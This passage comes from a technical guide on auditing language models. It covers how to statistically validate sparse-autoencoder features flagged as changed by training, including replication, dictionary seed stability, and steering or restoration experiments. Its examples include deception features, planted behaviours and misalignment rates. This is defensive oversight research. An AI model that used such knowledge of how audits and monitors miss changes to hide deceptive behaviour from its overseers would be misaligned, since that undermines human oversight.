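| Prompts from a new source | A change confined to one kind of text | Faults in the dictionary |
| A dictionary retrained with a new seed | A feature that depends on the dictionary's random start | Bias in the dictionary's training objective |
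| A different kind of dictionary | An artefact of one training objective | Faults in how the auditor ran the models |
| A repeated training run of the audited model | A change peculiar to one run | Any bias in a scanning method used both times |

The last row is necessary for a claim about a training recipe but not for a claim about one checkpoint. No row can substitute for another.

Changing one thing at a time makes a failed replication easier to interpret. In genetics, some of the best-supported associations replicated less often than expected when the second sample had different ancestry. The tested variant is often only near the one that causes the effect, and the two may not occur together in another population. Similarly, a latent that tracks flattery in customer-service chats may not track it in essays, so a change found in the chats may be real even if it fails to replicate on essays.

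### Testing on data that did not choose the feature

Double dipping means using the same data to choose features and to test them. Suppose training changed nothing, and the auditor takes the top 100 of 100,000 features. All 100 will have p-values below about 0.001 on the data used to choose them. On fresh documents, only about five will pass a one-sided test in the original direction at p < 0.05.

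The second test also needs much less correction, because the auditor is testing fewer features. *The genetic landscape of human functional brain connectivity* tested 18,852 genes against 3,321 brain connections, so its discovery threshold was 0.05 divided by about 63 million tests, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Six gene results passed, so the threshold for replicating them in 3,708 other people was 0.05/6, or 0.008.

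Replication helps most when a claim concerns one feature. A Bonferroni correction over the whole invented scan would detect a given real change only 15 per cent of the time. If the auditor instead picks the feature from the longer Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) list and tests it alone on an equal number of new documents, a real change has a 99 per cent chance of passing at p < 0.05. In the earlier example, a deception feature on the BH list had a 52 per cent chance of being a false discovery, and passing this second test lowers that to about 5 per cent.

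If the auditor wants to confirm as many features as possible, the total amount of data matters more. The table compares four designs that each limit the chance of any false report to 5 per cent.

| Design | Documents | Real changes found, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One scan with Bonferroni | Original number | 76 |
| Screen on half at p < 0.01, confirm on the other half with Bonferroni | Original number | 39 |
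| BH list from the original documents, confirmed on new ones with Bonferroni | Twice as many | 214 |
| One scan of all documents with Bonferroni | Twice as many | 368 |

Splitting the data roughly halves the number of real changes found. The working group advised researchers to use independent data sets instead of dividing one good study into two weak ones. Even with twice the documents, a single large scan finds more real changes than a scan followed by confirmation. Confirmation is still worthwhile because it also guards against choices the auditor made after seeing the first results, and because the new documents can come from another source. Text is usually easy to get, so an auditor can often collect more instead of splitting what they have.

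When a split is unavoidable, the auditor should divide the data by document, or by training run if the question is about the training recipe, and keep near-copies on the same side. The auditor must not use the confirmation data to choose layers, scores or thresholds. Changing the method after a failed confirmation and retesting on the same documents is double dipping.

The auditor should calculate in advance how many features ought to replicate. *Genome-wide analysis of brain age identifies 59 associated loci* estimated the expected number from each effect's size and the new sample, and counted a variant as replicated if it reached p < 0.05 in the expected direction. By that standard, about 334 of the 372 features on the BH list should replicate on an equal number of new documents. If only 250 did, it would probably mean that many of the changes were smaller on the new text or that the original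 standard errors were wrong. The calculation should use shrunken estimates, since raw ones would make the expected number too high.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Retesting a flagged feature on new text reuses the same dictionary, which depends partly on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the starting weights. Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent of their latents. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine of the smaller dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

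If flagged features are typical, only about 112 of the 372 on the BH list would have counterparts in a retrained dictionary of the larger kind. The other 260 would not all be false discoveries, because the model's activations may really have shifted along a direction that another dictionary lacks. But a missing counterpart casts doubt on whether that direction is a natural unit of the model that deserves its own name.

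Agreement between two dictionaries also counts as replication only if the dictionaries are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Two of them may therefore agree more than independently trained ones would.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52 per cent of features had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent had a match in at most 5 per cent. The features in this second, unstable group fired less often and mostly responded to word fragments, capitals or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the dictionary's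 reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other dictionaries, but the subspace they spanned did. The main directions of that subspace in one dictionary also described the unstable features of the others well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a two-dimensional plane. Different dictionaries found the plane but divided it up differently. The result on GPT-2 is less precise, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole activation space. An auditor who flags an unstable latent could use the T² statistic described earlier to test the subspace it shares with related latents, but could say something specific only if that subspace were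 much smaller than the one in GPT-2.

Stability across seeds does not rule out bias. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were by far the most stable in this study, with at most 0.6 per cent of features unstable. Yet an L1 penalty produced the thousands of false chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma. Retraining an L1 crosscoder with a new seed would probably reproduce many of these artefacts, so the auditor also needs a dictionary with a different training objective.

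Statistics from a single dictionary may partly substitute for training many dictionaries, which takes much more compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used six such statistics to predict which features would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

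The task was easier than an auditor's, because Lim and colleagues left out features that reappeared under some seeds but not others. All their dictionaries also saw the training text in the same order, which probably made the features more alike. The classifier worked almost as well on larger models in the same family, but on GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which flagged features to check first, but the predictions have not replaced retraining.

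### Matching features between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5,000 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 5,000 in another. The usual way to match them is to compare decoder directions. For each latent, the auditor can find the direction in the other dictionary with the highest cosine similarity and accept the match if the similarity is at least 0.7. Alternatively, the auditor can use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose were stricter, requiring the encoder and decoder directions to match the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

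A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so two perpendicular features in one dictionary can both match a single feature in the other. Nearest-neighbour matching would then count both as having reappeared, although at least one match must be poor. The risk seems greatest where directions are crowded.

Lim and colleagues checked for false matches in two ways. First, they randomly rotated one dictionary, which kept the angles between its features but destroyed any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. Second, they compared the features' activations. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for second-best matches. Both checks supported the matches, but an auditor should repeat them on their own dictionaries and require matched features to agree in activation as well as direction.

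The auditor must match a flagged feature to its counterpart without using the change they hope to replicate. If the feature has five plausible counterparts and the auditor picks the one that changed most, the chance of a false replication at p < 0.05 can rise from 5 to 23 per cent.

### How much depends on the analyst

A scan also involves many choices that competent people could make differently. Suppose an auditor could reasonably use either of two dictionaries, any of three scores, any of three sets of token positions, and activations with or without rescaling, giving 36 possible scans. If their errors were independent, an unchanged deception feature would have an 84 per cent chance of reaching p < 0.05 in at least one scan. The real figure would be lower because the scans share data, but still well above 5 per cent.

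The best measurements of this problem come from research on circuits, sets of connections inside a network that together produce a behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who receives something in a short story. The study combined published options for the search method, the measure of success and other settings into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves.

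The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Using the same measure of success for every analysis reduced the share of differing pairs only to 59 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because the circuits differed greatly in size, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the statements in 27 per cent of pairs still gave different layers.

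These figures weight every combination of settings equally, but two real auditors would probably make more similar choices. The study also covers one small model and one task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) also found large effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which used three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the examples and about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. With the data fixed, some changes of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was below 0.1, but several of these circuits had fewer than a dozen connections, so a few differences could change the figure a lot.

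Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. An auditor could calculate the same average for a list of flagged features. As with the gene rankings compared earlier, a list with high overlap would be repeatable but could still be wrong.

### What to fix before the scan

Preregistration means recording the analysis plan, with a date, before seeing the results. A plan for a scan should settle at least the following:

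- whether the claim concerns two checkpoints or a recipe, and the smallest change that counts
- the text, the unit of replication and which data to hold back for confirmation
- the dictionary, layer, token positions, score and any rescaling
- the null comparison, the rule for leaving out features, and the error rate
- how to match features in another dictionary
- what counts as a replication, and the chance of detecting one if the change is real
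- who decides which features relate to the feared behaviour, preferably without seeing the scores

When several options are equally reasonable, the auditor can plan to run them all and report how many of the results agree. The auditor can keep exploring after that, as long as they label any further results as exploratory and test them on new data.

Mahale preregistered the circuit study, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome and kept a dated log of every departure from the plan. In the planned comparison, the circuits looked less consistent than random sets of connections, but they were more consistent when Mahale compared sets of equal size. Mahale reported both results. Preregistration had prevented Mahale from choosing the comparison to suit the result, but it had not ensured that the comparison was fair.

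### Changed in at least r of n runs

Suppose an auditor has retrained a model five times and has a p-value for one feature in each run. Most ways of combining p-values test whether the feature changed in any run, so one extreme result can make the combined p-value small even if the other four runs show nothing. A partial conjunction test asks whether the feature changed in at least r of the n runs. A simple version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

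p(r of n) = (n − r + 1) × (the r-th smallest p-value)

If only r − 1 runs had really changed, the r smallest p-values would include at least one from the n − r + 1 unchanged runs. The multiplier is a Bonferroni correction for the number of unchanged runs, since any of them could produce a small p-value by chance. The test is valid under any dependence between runs.

For invented p-values of 0.0001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.40, the results are:

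| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in at least 1 run | 5 × 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| At least 2 | 4 × 0.002 | 0.008 |
| At least 3 | 3 × 0.004 | 0.012 |
| At least 4 | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 |
| All 5 | 1 × 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the 5 per cent level, the auditor can say that the feature changed in at least three runs. The auditor can choose the largest r that passes without further correction, because if the feature really changed in k runs, a wrong claim requires rejecting the true hypothesis that it changed in at most k. If the changes must also be in the same direction, the auditor should use one-sided p-values.

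To test a whole dictionary, the auditor calculates such a p-value for each feature and applies BH to the results. Suppose all 500 real changes in the invented scan occurred in each of five runs, with independent noise. If the auditor required a change in at least three runs, BH at 10 per cent would find about 287 of the real changes and almost no false ones. The single scan found 335 real changes and 37 false ones.

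The claim covers only the runs that the auditor tested. Even if a feature changed in all five runs, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on how often the recipe changes it is only 55 per cent. The auditor also needs control runs to determine whether the suspect data caused the change.

### Measuring agreement between two scans

The irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) needs two rankings of the features but no p-values. Statisticians developed it for repeated experiments that locate where proteins attach to DNA. The method assumes that the features form a reproducible group, in which a feature that ranks high in one scan tends to rank high in the other, and an irreproducible group, in which the two ranks are unrelated. Software converts the ranks into scores on a common scale, then estimates the size of each group and how closely the reproducible scores agree. From these estimates it calculates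 each feature's local IDR, which is the probability that the feature belongs to the irreproducible group. The IDR of a list is the average of its members' local IDRs.

In this example, 1 per cent of features are reproducible. Their scores have a mean of 2.5 in each scan and a correlation of 0.8 between scans. The other features' scores have a mean of 0 and are uncorrelated between scans. All scores have a variance of 1.

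| Feature | Scores in the two scans | Local IDR | IDR of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| B | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| C | 2.5 and 2.5 | 10% | 3.7% |
| D | 4.0 and 1.0 | 99.9% | 28% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the auditor would report A, B and C, but not D. Feature D has the highest score in one scan and the same average as C, but its two scores differ far more than those of a reproducible feature normally would.

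The software needs the full rankings because it uses the features that did not change to model disagreement between the rankings. If the scans use different dictionaries, the auditor must also match the features one to one, and unmatched features drop out of the analysis.

The IDR counts anything that both scans share as reproducible, so it is not a false discovery rate. In the earlier example, the unchanged features that the faulty dictionary distorted would have some of the lowest IDRs in the scan. The two scans should therefore differ in whatever the auditor doubts most. If that is the crosscoder's penalty, for example, one scan should use an L1 crosscoder and the other a BatchTopK one.

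## Testing flagged features by intervention

A change in a feature can replicate on new text, in new dictionaries and in new training runs, and still have no effect on what the model does. Training may have strengthened a feature that later layers don't use, or one whose effect another change cancels. To find out whether the change matters, an auditor has to alter the feature while the model runs and see how the output changes. This can be done by steering or by ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average.

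### Three claims and the test each needs

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Training changed the feature | A scan with a null comparison, then replication |
| The feature can drive the behaviour | Steering or ablation in one model |
| The change in the feature caused the change in behaviour | Restoring the feature's earlier values in the trained model |

A feature can pass the first two tests and fail the last. Suppose a model starts to lie when an auditor steers it with a deception feature, using a vector 40 per cent as long as a typical activation vector, the length Wang and colleagues used. If training raised the feature by only 2 per cent of the length of a typical activation vector, the auditor pushed twenty times as hard as training did. The feature can make the model lie at the auditor's strength, but its small rise in training may not be why the trained model lies.

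The restoration experiment uses the size of the real change:

1. Measure how often each model shows the behaviour on the same prompts.
2. While the trained model writes an answer, run the earlier model on the same text and record the feature's activation in both models at every token.
3. At each token, add (f_before − f_after) × d to the trained model's activations, where f is the feature's activation and d its direction. Leave everything else alone, including the part of the activations that the dictionary cannot reconstruct.
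4. Measure the behaviour again.

If the rate was 2 per cent before training, 40 per cent after training and 15 per cent with the feature restored, restoring it undid 25 points of the 38-point increase, or 66 per cent.

The reverse experiment puts the trained model's value into the earlier model. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls this cross-model activation patching, and tests whether one component's activation from a specialised model is enough to reproduce that model's internal control signal in the base model. Minder and colleagues similarly added groups of chat latents to a base model's activations, but measured predictions in general rather than one behaviour.

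In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the restoration experiment on image generators edited not to draw a particular thing, such as a cat. They gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed in one word ("cat" or "dog") and looked for features that responded less to that difference in the edited model. They then added the original model's average response on 30 such features to the edited model's activations. Across 67 combinations of concept and editing method, an automatic detector found the erased concept in 40 per cent of test images on average, compared with none before the intervention.

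This doesn't quite establish that weakening those features removed the concept. The researchers multiplied the original response by a factor between 0.5 and 32, choosing whichever worked best on separate images. A factor near 1 restores roughly what the edit took away, but a factor of 8 steers the model by amplifying the response well beyond its original level. The added vector also carries information about the concept and could produce it even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may therefore have drawn cats using information the researchers supplied rather than anything it had kept.

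### Why an association does not predict the effect of an intervention

Interventions take a lot of compute, but a feature's statistics don't, in general, show which ones are worth running, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* For example, two features might always have equal activations while later layers use only the second. The first then predicts the output as well as the second does, but removing it doesn't change the output.

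The general proof starts from the fact that natural text moves a model's activations in some directions and not in others. Let F(x) be the output when the activation vector is x, and define a second function

F*(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one observed vector and ζ is perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors. The added term is zero on all the observed data, so every correlation, p-value and importance score is the same for F and F*. But an edit that moves the activations by ū on average has an effect that differs between the two functions by ū · ζ. If any part of ū lies outside the observed directions, that difference can be any number, positive or negative. The data therefore fix neither the size nor the sign of the edit's effect.

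In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so it covered at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. More than 99.9 per cent of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A large and varied collection of text would cover far more, but features that rise and fall together would still be hard to tell apart.

Multiplying an edit by the model's gradient and averaging the result over prompts predicts the edit's effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution score works in much the same way.

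Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one based on association. They used eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, and estimated how important each latent's activation was for predicting the probability of the correct answer. They selected candidate latents by applying BH at 5 per cent within each task, then set these latents to zero one at a time and recorded the actual change in the answer's log-probability. The association-based prediction came from a probe, here a straight line fitted to the answer's log-probability against the latent's score at the last token.

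| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Latent–task pairs passing BH | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Correlation with real effect: gradient, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 50 | 92% | 21% | 0.94, 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 244 | 91% | 22% | 0.60, 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 481 | 93% | 17% | 0.57, −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 24 | 97% | 35% | 0.97, 0.42 |

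The probe's sign scores look worse than chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever a latent is inactive at the last token, even if it was active earlier. In the 331 latent–task pairs where both methods predicted an effect of some size, the probe's sign matched the gradient's in 217 (66 per cent). That is better than chance but still a poor guide, and the correlations in the last column are consistent with this.

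All these candidates had passed a correction for multiple testing. Yet for 208 of the 756 pairs with enough data (28 per cent), the gradient predicted that ablation would change the answer's log-probability by no more than a thousandth of a standard deviation on average. BH controls false claims of association, and these latents may well have been associated with the answer, so this was not a failure of BH. Strength of association was also a poor way to rank the candidates. The latent ranked first by association had the largest response to steering in only three of 28 combinations of model and task, about as many as random choice would give. When latents were ranked by gradient instead, the first had the largest response in 16.

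In one example, a latent's rank was a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent raised this to 0.353, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example partly because it favoured their method, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch typically is.

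Association is still useful for finding candidates. When the researchers ablated whole sets of latents on held-out prompts, sets chosen by gradient usually had larger effects than the BH-selected sets. However, the average difference was within the margin of error, and on Gemma 2 2B the BH-selected sets had larger effects. A scan for training-induced changes uses even less information, because its scores don't involve the output. Controlling its FDR therefore doesn't measure how many of the features that really changed affect behaviour.

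Gradients can also be misleading when the output is not linear in a latent's activation. In another example from the paper, a latent's activation x is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is x²/4. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The gradient predicts a drop of 1, while the probe happens to predict the correct value. In the steering experiments, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24 per cent of BH-selected pairs when the push equalled the latent's highest observed activation, and for 65 to 74 per cent when the push was five times that. An auditor can use gradients to decide what to test, but should run the real intervention before claiming an effect.

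### False successes among a thousand steering tests

Steering every feature on a shortlist is itself a multiple-testing problem. Suppose an auditor steers with 1,000 features one at a time, collects one answer to each of 44 prompts for each feature, and has a language model judge the answers. The judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless answers, and the auditor counts a feature as a success if the judge flags at least four of its answers. A feature that does nothing then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being counted as a success.

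| Procedure | False successes if all 1,000 features do nothing |
|---|---|
| One steering strength | 11 |
| Best of 5 strengths | 56 |
| Best of 15 strengths | 159 |
| One strength, judge wrong on 10% of answers | 653 |

If ten of the features worked and all ten passed, the best-of-five procedure would produce about 66 successes, 85 per cent of them false. The auditor can remove nearly all the false ones by retesting each success at its chosen strength on 440 new prompts and requiring at least 21 flagged answers. A feature that does nothing would average about nine flagged answers and pass only about three times in 10,000, while one that made the judge flag a tenth of the answers would almost always pass.

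Retesting does not fix the problem in the last row of the table. Strong steering often garbles a model's answers, and a judge may well make more mistakes on garbled text. If the judge's error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent, about two-thirds of inert features pass, and most of them would pass again on new prompts. Shi and colleagues saw this problem with images, when their detector gave credit for cat fur in a picture without a cat. An auditor can have people read a sample of the flagged answers without knowing which feature produced them. The auditor should also steer with directions that ought to have no effect and measure how often the judge flags the results.

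### Choosing controls, and drawing enough of them

The simplest control is a random direction scaled to the same length as the real steering vector, which tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction mostly points where natural activations vary little, and later layers may hardly respond to it. Other features from the dictionary make a harder test, especially if they are active about as often as the flagged feature and the auditor scales their vectors to the same length. For a restoration experiment, the best controls are features that training changed by a similar amount but that have no apparent connection with the behaviour.

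In the image study, the researchers scaled their controls to displace the activations by the same distance as the real intervention.

| What the researchers added to the edited model | Images in which the detector found the concept |
|---|---|
| Features that weakened after editing | 40% |
| Features that responded most strongly to the concept in the original model | 22% |
| Features for a different concept | 4% |
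| Random features, average of 16 draws | 2% |

The gap between 40 and 2 per cent rules out the size of the push as an explanation. The comparison with 22 per cent is more informative, because it suggests that choosing features by how much they had changed helped. But in a separate test on cats, features chosen for having weakened restored the cat in only eight of 48 images, while those chosen by another method's importance score restored it in 21.

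Most of these results were exploratory, and the researchers made some choices after seeing test images. For one editing method, the better of two set-ups restored cats in 76 per cent of images. When the researchers fixed the intervention in advance and generated new scenes, it restored cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for the random control. The effect is probably real, since seven successes to none would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but it is much smaller than the earlier figure suggested. The controls also used strengths chosen to suit the real features. An auditor who keeps the best of five strengths for a flagged feature should do the same for each control.

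A single random set of components can be a badly unrepresentative control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, and ablated those that seemed to help a model continue a repeated pattern. As a control, Xu ablated an equal number of random heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, ablating one random set raised accuracy on the test items from 4.05 to 36.05 per cent. With eight further random sets, accuracy averaged 8.02 per cent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the rise. In OLMo 1B, the eight further sets all gave accuracies between 0.75 and 1.95 per cent, close to the baseline of 1 per cent.

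Xu advises drawing at least five controls when the first has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough otherwise. But the first draw may look ordinary by luck. In Pythia 1B, a single control with an effect of 4 per cent would have looked ordinary and hidden a range of more than 35 points. Fixing the number of draws beforehand is safer. Removing the 11 heads that Xu's screen picked reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy to zero, lower than removing any of the nine random sets did, but nine draws cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

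The same matched random directions can serve as controls for many features, which makes it practical to use a large number of them. With 999 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. BH at 10 per cent over 1,000 features would then report something only if at least ten features had larger effects than every random direction. An auditor who expects fewer real causes than that should screen with a small set of controls and use the remaining compute to retest the features that pass.

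### When an intervention has no effect

The latents that failed Kassem and colleagues' steering checks may still have contributed to the planted behaviours, because a model may have several components that do the same job. Xu removed four heads that a small model used to recall a code word. Removing a single head lowered accuracy from 84 per cent to 83, 81, 77 or 60 per cent, depending on the head. Removing all four lowered it to 15 per cent, a drop nearly twice the sum of the four separate drops.

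Sometimes a spare component acts only when the main one fails. GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the station, and Tom gave a ticket to" with "Anna", using heads that copy the right name. Other heads take over if a researcher disables those, but look unimportant when tested alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace such misses to an interaction, meaning that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. They define it for two inputs to one model. The same arithmetic works for one input to two models:

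interaction = Y(trained) − Y(trained, feature restored) − Y(earlier, feature transplanted) + Y(earlier)

Y is how often the model shows the behaviour. Suppose training raised two features and Y rose from 2 to 40 per cent. The invented figures below show what happens when the auditor tests only one of them.

| How the two features combine | Trained model, one restored | Earlier model, one transplanted | Interaction, in points |
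|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 38% | 35% | −31 |
| Both are necessary | 3% | 3% | +36 |
| Their effects add up | 21% | 21% | 0 |

In the first row, restoring the feature suggests that it isn't a cause, but transplanting it shows that it can produce nearly all the behaviour by itself. In the second row, restoring the feature shows that the behaviour depends on it, even though the transplant suggests that it isn't a cause. An auditor who runs only one of these experiments will miss one kind of cause.

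Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two kinds of experiment can rank components very differently. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a task where the paired prompts differed by one word, but as low as 0.10 where the prompts differed more. They prove that the interaction shrinks as the two runs become more alike. The interaction may therefore be smaller after brief fine-tuning than after long fine-tuning, although their proof does not cover models with different weights.

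Testing features in pairs would reveal many redundant causes, but the 372 features on the BH list from the invented scan form 69,006 pairs. The auditor can run fewer experiments by first restoring all the flagged features at once. If the behaviour disappears, the auditor can return one feature at a time to its trained value and see whether the behaviour comes back. This finds features that are sufficient alone, and restoring each feature separately finds those that are necessary. The two series take 744 further experiments in total, so they need the same controls and correction as any other large set of tests.

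If restoring every flagged feature changes nothing, the cause may lie in a feature the scan missed, in another layer, or in the part of the activations that the dictionary cannot reconstruct. In work by Shi and colleagues, for example, small sets of features almost never brought back the painting styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner, but adding the average difference between whole activation vectors restored their brushwork. The researchers therefore limit each negative result to the direction and strength they tested.

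The number of answers also limits how low a rate of misalignment the test can rule out. If a steered model gives no misaligned answers to 44 independent prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 6.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To bring that upper bound below 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 300 prompts with no misaligned answers.
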